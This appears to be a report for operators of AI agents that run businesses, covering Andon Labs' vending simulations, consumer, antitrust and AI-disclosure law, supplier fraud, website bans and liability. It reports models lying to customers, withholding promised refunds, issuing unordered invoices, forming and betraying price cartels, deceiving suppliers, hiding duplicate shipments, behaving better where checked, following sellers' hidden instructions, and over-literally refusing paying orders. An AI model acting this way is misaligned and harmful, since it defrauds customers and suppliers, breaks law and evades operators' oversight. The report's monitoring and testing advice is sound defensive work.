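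Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 and earned less, but its honesty doesn't explain the difference. It also fell for fraudulent suppliers, charged too much and often left its vending machine nearly empty. An operator should test a model's honesty and its business sense separately.

These findings show that several leading models will deceive people for money in this setting, but they aren't enough to estimate how often a model lies or to predict how many customers a particular shop will mislead. Andon Labs selected striking examples and didn't report in its posts what share of all messages were false. An agent that openly refuses a refund isn't lying, although it may be breaking the law or the shop's own policy.

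### Do simulated customers matter?

A model that withholds a $3.50 refund from a simulated customer might still tell real customers the truth, just as an honest person may bluff at poker. No real person loses money in the simulation, and the model may be acting on that basis. Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". The instruction to do whatever it takes makes it more plausible that the model was treating the task as a game.

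Some evidence from real businesses supports this reading. In Andon Labs' real-money trial, Claude Fable 5.2, a later version of the model, refused to enter a false birth date on a sign-up form, calling it "a false statement about identity". It also made 11 of the trial's 12 sales. Even in the simulation, Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud when Andon Labs tried to make it do so.

But other models have misled real people. Neon made its false promises to real customers and twice entered made-up birth dates. Qwen sent its invoices to real people, and Claudius gave real customers a false payment account, though that may have been a mistake. The real-money trial ran only five businesses per model for 77 hours, so it can't show how Fable 5.2 would behave over a year or how often Neon would make false promises.

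An agent can also be wrong about whether it is in a simulation. Real and simulated customers both reach it as text, and it may see little else of the world. If it treats customers worse whenever it believes they are simulated, a strange name or an unlikely order could lead it to deny a real customer a refund. Telling the agent that its customers are real might help, but testers can tell it the same thing in a simulation, so it has reason to doubt the statement.

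Andon Labs offers a more worrying explanation, which it labels speculative, for Fable 5's mixture of lies and refusals. The model may avoid the acts that are easiest to detect rather than those that do the most harm. The lab also thought that Opus 4.8 behaved better mainly to avoid consequences, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. If this is right, an agent will be most honest where it expects someone to check, so checking refunds and invoices would discourage lies as well as catch them.

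### One sales email under US law

Suppose an agent opened a résumé-writing business yesterday and has no customers. The agent emails a job seeker in California as "Emma Clarke, Head of Client Success", with the subject line "Re: your application". The email claims that the business has helped 2,000 people find work since 2019 and that its résumés pass every employer's screening software. It offers a rewrite for $49 and includes no postal address or way to unsubscribe.

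The claims about the business are deceptive under the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits statements likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, so the claims are deceptive whether the agent lied or made an error. The claim about screening software needs evidence. *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026), a guide from the law firm Venable, adds that the overall impression must not mislead, so the operator can't defend the email by pointing to one accurate sentence.

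The size of the penalty depends on which law the email breaks. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC normally can't obtain civil penalties for a deceptive advert alone, but it can if the advertiser also breaks a specific FTC rule or an earlier order. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has banned fake reviews, including those written by AI. If the agent added a testimonial from an invented customer, the operator could also face penalties under that rule.

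The email also breaks the CAN-SPAM Act, the federal law on commercial email. The subject line falsely implies an earlier conversation, and the message lacks a postal address and a way to opt out. The FTC warns that the law covers single messages as well as bulk mailings and makes no exception for email to businesses. Each unlawful email can bring a penalty of up to $53,088, according to the FTC. Adaptive Security's *CAN-SPAM Act Requirements* (2026) still gave that figure in August.

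If the agent sent this email to 500 people, the theoretical maximum penalty would be $26,544,000. Actual penalties are far lower. The largest under this law, according to Adaptive Security, is the $2.95 million that the security company Verkada agreed to pay in 2024. A small operator is unlikely to face a penalty near the maximum, but even a tiny fraction of it could exceed everything the business earns.

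US law lets a business email strangers without their consent if it meets these requirements and stops when they opt out. Many other countries are stricter. In the EU, a business generally needs consent before sending marketing email to an individual, with an exception for existing customers. An agent that gets an address from a public forum may not know which country the person lives in, so the operator should either exclude people whose country is unknown or apply the stricter rule to them.

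### One invoice

The person doesn't reply to the email, but two days later the agent sends them an invoice for a $49 résumé rewrite, with payment due within a week.

The invoice is deceptive because it implies that the person owes money. Calling it an invoice probably doesn't exempt it from the CAN-SPAM Act. The act is more lenient toward messages about a transaction the customer has already agreed to, but this person hadn't agreed to one. EU law treats marketing material that includes an invoice for a product the consumer hasn't ordered as always unfair, and prohibits it.

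A deliberate scheme to collect money this way could also be wire fraud, a federal crime, but prosecutors would have to prove intent to defraud. That could be difficult if the operator didn't know about the invoices, although an operator who learns of them and lets them continue is in a much weaker position. Either way, the business should cancel unpaid invoices immediately and refund anyone who paid. It shouldn't wait for complaints, because some recipients will pay $49 without noticing they never ordered anything.

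### The Air Canada decision

A chatbot's statement about refunds has already led to a well-known legal case. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website in November 2022 while booking a flight after a grandmother's death. The chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket, but Air Canada's policy did not allow this.

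The chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy. According to the law firm Lerners, the chatbot told customers to apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, while the linked page excluded applications after travel. Moffatt didn't open the link. The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, according to Law360, and the tribunal rejected that defense.

The British Columbia tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded $650.88 in damages, which Mondaq describes as essentially the difference between the fare Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare. Moffatt didn't have to show that the chatbot or anyone at the airline intended to mislead.

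Business Law Today notes that this decision came from a tribunal, not a court, and courts in other countries don't have to follow it. But the reasoning would be easy to apply to a shop run by an agent. The tribunal didn't expect a customer to check one part of a website against another, so a link to the terms at the bottom of an agent's email may not protect the operator.

An agent can also repeat a mistake quickly. If it made the same promise to 500 customers and each was entitled to $650.88, the total would be $325,440. Whether the operator or another company would pay depends on contracts and liability.

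### Telling people they are dealing with an AI

The name "Emma Clarke" could also mislead customers into thinking the agent is a person. Since 2019, California law has prohibited using a bot to communicate online with someone in the state with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to sell something. Whoever uses the bot is not liable under this law if they clearly and conspicuously disclose that it is a bot.

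The law doesn't require every bot to identify itself, and an operator could dispute both the intent and whether the law covers the setting. An operator who told the agent to pose as Emma and exaggerate its record would have a hard time denying intent, while one who never saw the message would have a better argument. The law also defines "online" in terms of public websites and apps, so it applies more clearly to a shop's chat window than to a private email. Disclosing in both places would cost much less than litigating whether the law covers email.

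The EU has gone further with Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). A recent amendment postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems but left most of Article 50 in place. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that the article contains four obligations, covering interactive AI, synthetic content, emotion recognition and biometric categorization, and deepfakes. A shop that only chats with customers and sends them email mainly has to consider the first two.

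People must be able to know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. An email signed with a human name, such as Emma Clarke, wouldn't make it obvious. The duty falls on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name. When an operator rents an agent from a business platform, the provider may well be the platform, but an operator who builds an agent and uses it under their own brand may be the provider. An operator who rents an agent should therefore check that the platform's disclosure appears in the messages customers receive.

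Providers must also put a machine-readable mark on text, images, audio and video that their systems generate, subject to some exceptions. According to SAIG, a website on AI regulation, the only postponement was for systems already on the market before August 2026, which had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A hidden mark doesn't replace the disclosure, because a customer reading an email can't see it.

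Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The act caps fines for small companies at the lower of the two figures, so a small company with a turnover of €100,000 would face at most €3,000. Refunds and blocked accounts are probably a greater risk to a very small operator.

### Controls on messages

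The operator should start with a list of approved facts about the product and the business. Each entry should give the exact claim, the evidence for it, the person who approved it and the date it expires. The claim that a mug is dishwasher-safe might stay valid until the supplier changes the mug, while "ships within 24 hours" might need checking every morning. The agent can propose new entries but must not be able to add them itself.

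Numbers that change should come directly from the business's records. If an email mentions the number of customers, software can insert the current count of completed orders when the email goes out. This prevents the agent from writing "hundreds" when the count is 8.

The next step is to check each message before it goes to a customer. Ordinary software can do much of this by comparing the message with records the agent can't edit.

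| Part of the message | What to check it against | If it doesn't match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product fact or delivery date | Approved facts and current stock | Hold for a person |
| Age or size of the business | Company records and completed orders | Remove the claim |
| Review | The customer's order and original words | Remove the review |
| Amount owed | An order the customer placed | Block the message |
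| Refund confirmation | The payment processor's record | Hold until the money is sent |
| Sender, postal address and opt-out | Approved template and opt-out list | Block the message |

Software can easily find a price or a date in a message, but it may miss a vague false claim such as "everyone loves it". A second language model can look for such claims, though it may share the agent's weaknesses, as Seymour Cash did in Project Vend. A person could approve every new type of message for the first few weeks, and after that only messages that contain a new claim. Approving a template doesn't cover text the agent adds to it later.

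An operator can prevent false invoices more simply by not letting the agent create any. Most small shops can take all their payments through a checkout page where the customer starts the purchase. If the business needs invoices, software, not the agent, should issue them, and only for order numbers that came from the checkout or a signed contract. The agent's Stripe access should also exclude invoices, or the agent could bypass this software.

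The operator should make it easier for the agent to pay a refund than to refuse one. The agent can approve any refund that the shop's policy allows, within the operator's existing payment limits, but a person reviews each refusal. The shop will lose some money to false complaints, but the operator can cap that loss, and an agent rewarded for profit has little reason to be too generous. If an agent does give money away, as Claudius did, the operator will see it in the daily total.

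The software should also treat promising a refund and paying it as one action. When the agent approves a refund, the software should send the money first and tell the customer only after the payment processor accepts the payment. Opus 4.6 could promise a $3.50 refund without paying it because messaging the customer and sending the money were separate steps.

The agent's first message could open with this disclosure: "I'm an AI agent working for Northside Posters. Reply PERSON to reach a member of staff." It should give the business's real name, and a person must answer those replies. Software should insert the line automatically, because the agent might leave it out if it found that the line reduced sales. The operator should sign messages with something like "Northside Posters AI agent", since a human name and job title would undermine the disclosure.

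All these controls will miss some false statements, so a person also needs to read a random sample of conversations. The chance of finding at least one false message in a sample is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the share of messages that are false and n is the number the person reads. If 1% are false, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including one, and the operator needs 299 for a 95% chance. If 5% are false, 59 are enough. At two minutes each, 299 messages take about ten hours, which is reasonable before a large campaign but not every day.

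The operator should read every complaint, every refused refund and every message that a customer disputes, because a random sample is a poor way to find rare but expensive mistakes. Each week, the operator should also use software to compare all promised refunds with actual payments. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) quotes Andon Labs' founders as saying that they monitor every interaction in their real-world experiments. Monitoring every interaction would be expensive for a larger business, but a new shop with 20 customers can do it in an afternoon.

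The operator can also test the agent by posing as a customer, using an ordinary name and a believable order so that the agent is less likely to recognize the test. They might ask for a delivery date that isn't in the records, request a refund the policy allows, and ask whether they are talking to a person. They should repeat these requests whenever the platform changes the model, because the new version may be less honest than the old one, as GPT-6 Sol was compared with GPT-5.5.

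Strict controls can also lose good sales. In Andon Labs' real-money trial, GPT-6.2 Astra applied a 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away customers who were ready to pay. The operator should review a few of the orders the agent refused along with the messages it sent, and rewrite any rule that led it to refuse orders the business could have filled.

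## Dealing with competitors, suppliers and platforms

An agent running a business may agree on prices with rivals, which is illegal. It may also pay a dishonest supplier or get the business banned from a website it depends on.

### A price floor in a simulation

In the July 2026 round of Vending-Bench Arena, Andon Labs had three models run rival vending machines. Libero's *Cosa succede se l'IA prende il controllo di un'attività commerciale?* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that all three charge at least $2.15 for a drink they bought for $1.50. Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 accepted. GPT-5.6 Sol then charged $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

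Each seller has an incentive to cheat. Suppose the three machines sell 300 drinks a day between them, and buyers always choose the cheapest. If all three sellers keep to the floor, each sells 100 drinks and makes 100 × $0.65 = $65. If one undercuts the others by a cent, it sells all 300 and makes 300 × $0.64 = $192, almost as much as the three would have made together.

Cheating is profitable only until the other sellers respond. If they cut their prices to cost the next morning, the cheat makes $192 once and then nothing. Three days at the floor would have earned $195, so a seller who expects the agreement to last that long does better by keeping it. If the others take a week to notice, the cheat makes $1,344, which would take 21 days to earn under the agreement. Agents can check prices every few minutes, which could make their cartels more stable than those of people who check once a week.

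The agents in the simulation were not very reliable partners. Across the six games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus 5 promised Kimi that it would not lower its water price again that year, but 12 days later it cut the price from $2.45 to $2.29 because GPT-5.6 Sol had cut its own. Opus 5 also offered GPT-5.6 Sol new price floors while secretly lowering its own prices on the most profitable products. GPT-5.6 Sol refused the offer and reported it to the simulation's management, but according to TechRepublic, every such report got the same automated reply and no action.

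Andon Labs says that Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six games. At one point the model identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but it later proposed price floors and a division of products.

Earlier Claude models had colluded too. Futurism describes a cartel led by Claude Opus 4.6 that raised the price of water to $3. In five arena games reported in June, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start a cartel, although Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations. In other simulations, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. The difference is suggestive, but a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if both models were equally prone to collude. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered presenting an agreement as "market stabilization".

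The newest models did better in the four games Andon Labs reported in September. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 formed no cartels, and Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 in those games, so a model can earn a good profit without fixing prices. Four games are too few to rule out that one of these models would collude with a more persuasive partner.

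### Agreements and similar prices

Competition law treats an agreement on prices differently from prices that happen to match. In the US, the Sherman Act prohibits competitors from agreeing on prices, even if the price is reasonable or the agreement is unwritten. If real companies had accepted GPT-5.6 Sol's price floor, they would have broken the law as soon as they accepted, and GPT-5.6 Sol's one-cent cut would not have undone the violation. The maximum penalties are $100 million for a company, and $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual.

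Small sellers can be prosecuted for price fixing even when they use software to do it. In 2015, David Topkins, who sold posters through Amazon's marketplace, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with other poster sellers. They had agreed to coordinate their pricing software, and Topkins wrote code to carry out the agreement. He agreed to pay a $20,000 fine.

If a rival rejects a proposal to collude, there is no agreement. But the FTC has brought cases against companies for making such proposals, using its separate power over unfair competition.

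EU law can also hold a business liable for collusion if it stays silent. In the *Eturas* case, travel agencies shared an online booking system, and its administrator sent them a message about capping discounts at 3%. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an agency that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part in collusion unless it distanced itself, for example by objecting. If an agent reads a rival's price proposal and doesn't respond, its operator could therefore have to rebut the same presumption.

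Two sellers may lawfully charge the same high price if each decides alone. A petrol station owner can read the sign across the road, conclude that cutting prices would start a price war, and leave their own unchanged. An agent can do the same with prices on public websites.

Independent pricing is harder to distinguish from coordinated pricing when competing shops rent agents from the same business platform. If the platform uses one shop's private sales data to set another's prices, the shops may be coordinating through it even if they never communicate. Since January 2026, California has specifically prohibited using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. An operator should ask the platform whether its pricing tool uses other customers' data.

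### High prices without an agreement

Agents may also settle on high prices without communicating, and competition law mostly doesn't prohibit this. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models would set high prices this way. Each agent saw past prices and sales, set a price for the next round and left notes for itself. The agents couldn't message each other, and nobody told them to collude.

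Fish and colleagues used a standard test market from economics, in which each unit costs $1 to supply. Two sellers who compete fully would charge about $1.47, while one company that owned both would charge about $1.92. The agents quickly settled above the competitive price. Small changes in the prompt affected how much they charged. Agents told to avoid undermining profitability charged more than agents reminded that lower prices usually sell more. The researchers traced part of the effect to the agents' efforts to avoid price wars.

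According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Calvano and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that simpler programs using Q-learning, a form of trial and error, could learn to charge more than the competitive price. But those programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, too many for most real shops, while the language models needed only a few hundred. Language models can also avoid competing by dividing up a market, as agents did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) when they chose how much of several products to sell.

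Researchers disagree about whether AI agents would collude on prices in real markets. One paper cited in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) argues that the risk justifies certifying agents before they make market decisions. Another paper cited there, *On the fragility of AI agent collusion*, found that prices fell from 22% above the competitive level to 10% above it when the agents differed in how much they valued future profits, and to 7% when one had less data than the other. Adding more agents also broke up the collusion.

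If ten sellers shared the 300 drinks, each would make only $19.50 a day at the price floor and would need ten days to earn what it could make in one day by undercutting the others. A new online shop usually has far more than ten competitors, and some are run by people who will cut prices for reasons an agent can't predict. High prices without an agreement are therefore more likely in a small local market or among a few sellers of a specialized product.

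Some evidence comes from a real market of that kind. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed only with each other, margins rose only if both had adopted it. The software was not a language model, and the economists had to infer which stations used it, but the result makes it harder to dismiss the simulations as irrelevant to real markets.

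An operator needs to be able to show how its agent set prices. If an investigator asks why two shops charged the same price for months, a log showing that the agent based its prices on its own costs and sales and on public prices will help. The operator should record these inputs each time the price changes, along with any messages to or from competitors.

### Suppliers who mislead the agent

A supplier can overcharge an agent that doesn't know the usual price of what it is buying. If 500 drinks normally cost $1.50 each and a supplier charges $2.40, the agent overpays by $450. If it then sells the drinks at $2.15, it loses 25 cents on each one. The agent might notice the loss only after buying the stock.

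Bad advice can also come from a competitor. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 steered its rivals toward expensive suppliers. In June, Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on buying stock from it, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. An agent running a real business can't assume that a tip about a wholesaler is meant to save it money.

When buyers and sellers both use agents, an offer's timing may matter more than its quality. In 2025, Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace, a simulation in which agents for customers negotiated with agents for businesses. The models strongly favored the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering a better product. Some models also followed instructions that sellers had hidden in their messages and redirected all their payments to those sellers, while Claude Sonnet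 4 resisted every attack. These models are now old, and current ones may do better, but an operator can easily reduce the bias toward first offers by making the agent wait for three quotes.

False documents are hard for an agent to detect because it can read a safety certificate without being able to tell who issued it. A forged certificate for a toy may contain the right laboratory's name, a plausible number and an accurate description. To verify it, someone has to contact the laboratory using details from its own website. Someone also has to check with a familiar supplier when an email that appears to come from it gives new bank details. Faking such emails is a common fraud against businesses run by people.

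### Agents that mislead suppliers

Agents also deceive suppliers, as Opus 5.5 did with its invented price history. In Andon Labs' September tests, Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler charging $2.55 to match a price of $2.45. Two steps later it told another supplier that the wholesaler's price was $2.45. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it was never charged for. Grok received duplicate shipments and wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide them.

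The gains are small compared with the risk. A discount of ten cents on 500 drinks saves $50, but a supplier who discovers the lie can stop selling to the business, demand payment in advance, or sue for its loss. A business that knowingly keeps goods delivered by mistake usually has to return or pay for them. The operator can check for both problems by comparing deliveries with invoices every week and requiring the agent to attach the original quote whenever it mentions another supplier's price.

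The simulated suppliers may have been too trusting, since a human wholesaler could ask to see the competing quote. But the simulation may become more realistic as more wholesalers use agents to answer email.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The agent will also use websites whose owners may not want it there. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity tests whether a website can use anti-hacking law to keep agents out. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an Assistant that can browse and shop on a user's instructions. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the Assistant violated its terms by entering customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent.

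Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against accessing computers without authorization, and a similar California law. Perplexity said Amazon was trying to suppress a product that undermined Amazon's advertising. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems while the case continues.

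Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the judge in Amazon's case against Perplexity relied on an earlier case, *Power Ventures*. In that case, an appeals court found that a company broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) by continuing to collect data from Facebook, with users' permission, after Facebook told it to stop. Amazon had also sent Perplexity a letter telling it to stop, so on this reasoning a customer could not authorize an agent that Amazon had forbidden.

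On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, vacated the injunction. It held that the user, not Perplexity or the Assistant, was accessing Amazon, so Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had previously ruled on agents and the CFAA.

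The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. It concerns a temporary order, and McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) explains that the case now returns to the lower court. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) stresses that the court decided the question on the facts presented. Amazon may still have other claims. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* (2026) predicts that companies will rely more on their terms of service, which they can enforce as a contract or by closing accounts.

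### An agent with nobody directing each step

The court's reasoning depends partly on how the Assistant works. When a user asks for an item, the Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next, according to the opinion as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The court concluded that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on direction from the user.

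A business-operating agent may have no such user. Suppose an operator tells an agent on Monday to make money, and on Thursday the agent decides to buy mugs on Amazon. It runs on a platform's servers and uses an account it opened itself. The operator doesn't know about the purchase and may be asleep when it happens.

The operator could argue that they are the user, because they started the agent and the purchases are for their business. People routinely use software that acts while they are away. Amazon could answer that the operator never directed the agent to its site, so the platform that runs the agent is accessing the site, not the operator. The ruling doesn't settle this, and a court outside the Ninth Circuit wouldn't have to follow it.

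Establishing that the operator is the one accessing Amazon might not help the operator much, because a letter telling the operator to stay out would then apply to it directly. Under *Power Ventures*, continuing after that letter could violate the CFAA. The risk would be greater if the agent responded to a ban by opening another account under a new name.

### What a ban costs

A website can ban an agent without going to court. LinkedIn's terms prohibit bots, and it removed the profiles of HurumoAI's agents. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has prohibited agents that place orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission. An agent that finds cheap stock on eBay could therefore break the agreement by buying it. Amazon allows its sellers' agents to use its systems, but they must identify themselves and stop when Amazon tells them to.

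Losing an account can cost a business far more than it stood to gain from the task that caused the ban. Suppose a shop sells $6,000 a month through one marketplace and keeps 20% after all costs. A two-month ban costs it $2,400 in profit. The marketplace may also hold $3,000 in recent sales while it handles returns, just as supplier bills fall due, so a profitable shop could run out of cash. The shop may also lose its customer reviews.

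Suppose the agent collects competitors' prices by scraping the marketplace's pages, which saves the $60 a month that an approved data service would cost. With $2,400 at stake, scraping is worthwhile only if the chance that it leads to a ban is below 2.5% a month. An operator who doesn't know that chance should pay for the service. This calculation leaves out the possibility that the marketplace will link the operator's other accounts to the banned one and close them too.

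Some dependence on a single company is hard to avoid, especially for a new shop. The operator can keep copies of product listings, order records and customer contacts that the business may lawfully retain. A second payment processor is also useful, but the operator should set it up before the first one freezes the account, because a new application may take longer during the freeze.

### Rules to set before launch

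The agent should never talk to a competitor about prices, discounts, quantities or how to divide customers. Software can hold every message to a known competitor, including those sent through social media or a marketplace's inbox, until a person has read it. The operator will occasionally need an exception, for example to buy stock from another shop, and should handle that conversation personally.

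If a rival proposes a price agreement, the agent should forward the message to the operator and not reply. The operator should refuse in writing, keep a copy, and ask a lawyer before changing prices in the following weeks. The agent can still read public prices if the website's terms allow it, and match or undercut them.

These rules belong in the agent's instructions as well as in the software. TechRepublic recommends adding explicit limits to any instruction to maximize profit, such as bans on making false claims to other businesses and coordinating prices. It cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test in which a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behavior in every model tested. But Opus 5 identified the Sherman Act problem unprompted and colluded anyway, so an instruction alone isn't enough. Before launch, the operator can pose as a rival, send the agent a price-fixing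 offer and see how it responds.

For each new supplier, a person should confirm the company's registration, call it on a number found independently, and compare its price with those of at least two other suppliers. The first order should be no larger than the business can afford to lose. Any change of bank details needs another call, even if the supplier has delivered reliably for a year. These checks might take half an hour, which is sensible for $500 of stock but excessive for a $5 sample, so the operator can set an amount below which the agent may buy on its own.

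The agent should access websites through official interfaces, which are connections a company provides for software. These usually have published limits and a key that identifies the account, so the company can slow the agent down or ask for a change before banning it. If a website has no such interface and its terms prohibit automation, a person should do the task or the business should go without it. When a site blocks the agent or asks it to stop, the agent should stop and tell the operator. It should not be able to get back in by creating another account, changing its name or switching to a different internet address.

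## Who answers for what the agent does

Nobody can sue or fine an AI agent under current law, so anyone it harms has to claim against a person or a company. The right defendant depends on the kind of harm, and the claimant has to prove different things against each possible defendant.

### Why the agent itself can't pay

A claimant can sue a person, or an organization that the law treats as a person, such as a company, but not a program. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a guide from the law firm Dickinson Wright, lists the parties a claimant might sue instead: the developer, the platform, the business that turned the agent on, and the employee who set it to work.

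An agent with a wallet still can't pay its own debts, because the money belongs to the operator or the operator's company. Under admiralty law, a claimant can sue a ship, and a court can seize and sell it at the owner's loss. Selling an agent would recover very little, because it consists of a rented model, some ordinary software and a file of notes. A legislature could make agents legal persons, as legislatures did with companies. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering this for the most advanced robots, but the EU has not adopted the idea.

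A single case makes the legal routes easier to compare. Suppose an operator has an agent run a shop called Northside Posters and tells it to "grow the business." The agent starts selling personalized neon wedding signs, which the operator never mentioned. It promises delivery in three weeks, takes 60 orders at $180 each, and spends $3,000 of the $10,800 on adverts. It orders the signs on credit from a workshop for $5,000. The workshop had quoted ten weeks, so the signs will arrive after the weddings.

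### Contracts that nobody reviewed

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, the operator can't avoid a contract just because no person at Northside agreed to sell a sign. A contract can form between a customer and a program that works without anyone's review, or between two programs when no person knows about the deal. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

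The act dates from 1999, and its drafters assumed that programs would follow preset instructions. But they recognized in their commentary that AI might one day let programs act autonomously, and they left courts to interpret the act accordingly.

The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule but also requires the program's action to be legally attributable to the person it binds. Neither act settles whether a particular deal is attributable to the operator.

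An operator can sometimes escape a contract that contains an obvious mistake. If the agent listed a $180 sign at $1.80 and a buyer ordered 50, a court might cancel the sale because the buyer must have noticed. This rule is harder to apply when the buyer is also a program. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading software exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the trades after asking what the winning side's programmer knew when he wrote the software. That test works poorly for a language model that sets its own prices, since no programmer chose them.

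### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US agency law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent. Dickinson Wright points out that this makes it harder for a company to avoid responsibility. If the AI agent is only a tool, Northside itself offered the signs for sale, whatever the operator privately intended.

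A court might instead compare the agent with an employee. It would then ask whether the agent had authority to make the deal.

Actual authority comes from the operator's instructions to the agent, including what they reasonably imply. An instruction to keep the shop stocked with mailing tubes clearly covers ordering them. "Grow the business" probably covers picture frames too, and perhaps neon signs. "Sell only posters" would exclude the signs. For a human employee, the test depends partly on what the employee reasonably believed the employer wanted. A court may not want to decide what a language model believed, so it might instead ask how a sensible person would have read the instruction.

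Apparent authority comes from what the operator led outsiders to believe. Suppose Northside's agent has bought frames from the workshop all year, using Northside's email address, and Northside has paid every bill. The operator has privately limited orders to $500, but the agent places one for $5,000. The operator probably has to pay, because the workshop doesn't know about the limit and has good reason to think the order is authorized.

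An agent can't create this authority just by claiming to have it. The operator can also keep regular suppliers from believing the agent has it by telling them in writing that any order above $500 needs a named person's approval. A supplier who has read that notice can't reasonably rely on the agent's claim that it can place a $5,000 order.

Ratification happens when someone learns about an unauthorized deal and accepts it. If the operator finds the neon signs on the website, understands what the agent has promised, and keeps the customers' money, the operator has probably ratified the sales. The operator can't then keep the $10,800 and reject the delivery dates. An operator who doesn't want the deals can avoid ratifying them by taking down the page, telling customers and the workshop immediately, and returning the money. But this won't cancel a contract that already binds the operator through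 apparent authority.

A human employee who makes a deal without any authority can be personally liable to compensate the other party, but an AI agent can't. If the court also releases the operator, the other party bears the whole loss. This gives courts a practical reason to hold operators to their agents' deals.

### Carelessness and defective products

A customer whose sign misses the wedding needs only her order confirmation and the missed date for a contract claim, and doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If she bought a replacement elsewhere for $260, she can generally recover her $180 and the extra $80. If all 60 customers did the same, Northside would owe them $15,600. The workshop's bill brings the total to $20,600, and only $7,800 of the sales money is left.

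Negligence matters more when the claimant has no contract with the business. Keith (2026), reporting in *Panel* on an October discussion at the Congressional Internet Caucus, writes that such a claimant generally has to prove a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury the law recognizes, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. Many US courts refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a claim against the developer or the platform over the missed delivery would be weak.

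Suppose instead that one sign arrives, overheats and burns a guest. The guest can sue the workshop that made it. In most US states, the guest can also sue Northside for selling a defective product, without proving that Northside was careless. The guest might add a negligence claim because the operator let an agent choose electrical goods without anyone checking their safety certificates.

The guest could try to hold the developer liable by arguing that the agent is a defective product. US courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product, but in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed. The guest would still have to identify a defect, such as the agent's ability to start selling a new kind of product without asking anyone. But if the platform offered a setting that required approval for new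 products and the operator turned it off, the operator looks more responsible than the developer.

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and they can argue that someone else was at fault. If the burned guest sued, Northside couldn't defend itself by saying the agent chose the sign on its own, but it could argue that the workshop's faulty wiring caused the burn.

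*Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (Hawthorne, 2026) reports that leaders of prominent AI companies have recently said that even the best safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorized actions that harm others. A claimant could use those statements to show that a developer foresaw the risk. The statements also make it harder for an operator to claim that it did not expect such harm.

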